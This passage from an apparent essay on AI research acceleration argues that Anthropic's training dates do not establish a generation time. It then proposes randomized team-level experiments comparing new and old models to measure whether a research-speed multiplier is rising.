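The training dates of Anthropic's unreleased models show why the time between generations needs a careful definition. Three training runs finished within about four months, but this does not establish a generation time of a month or two, because Anthropic may have developed the models in parallel and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed to the next.

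A company could measure the multiplier more directly by running a randomized experiment whenever it had a new model. For a month or two, randomly chosen research teams would use the new model while the others kept the previous one. Independent reviewers who did not know which teams had the new model would compare the results. The company would have to assign whole teams, so that individuals could not opt out as they did in METR's trial, and give every team the same computing power for experiments. Each experiment would show how much the new model sped up research compared with the old one. If each new model brought at least as large a proportional gain as the last, the multiplier would still be rising. The company would then have to compare that rise with how quickly the research was getting harder.
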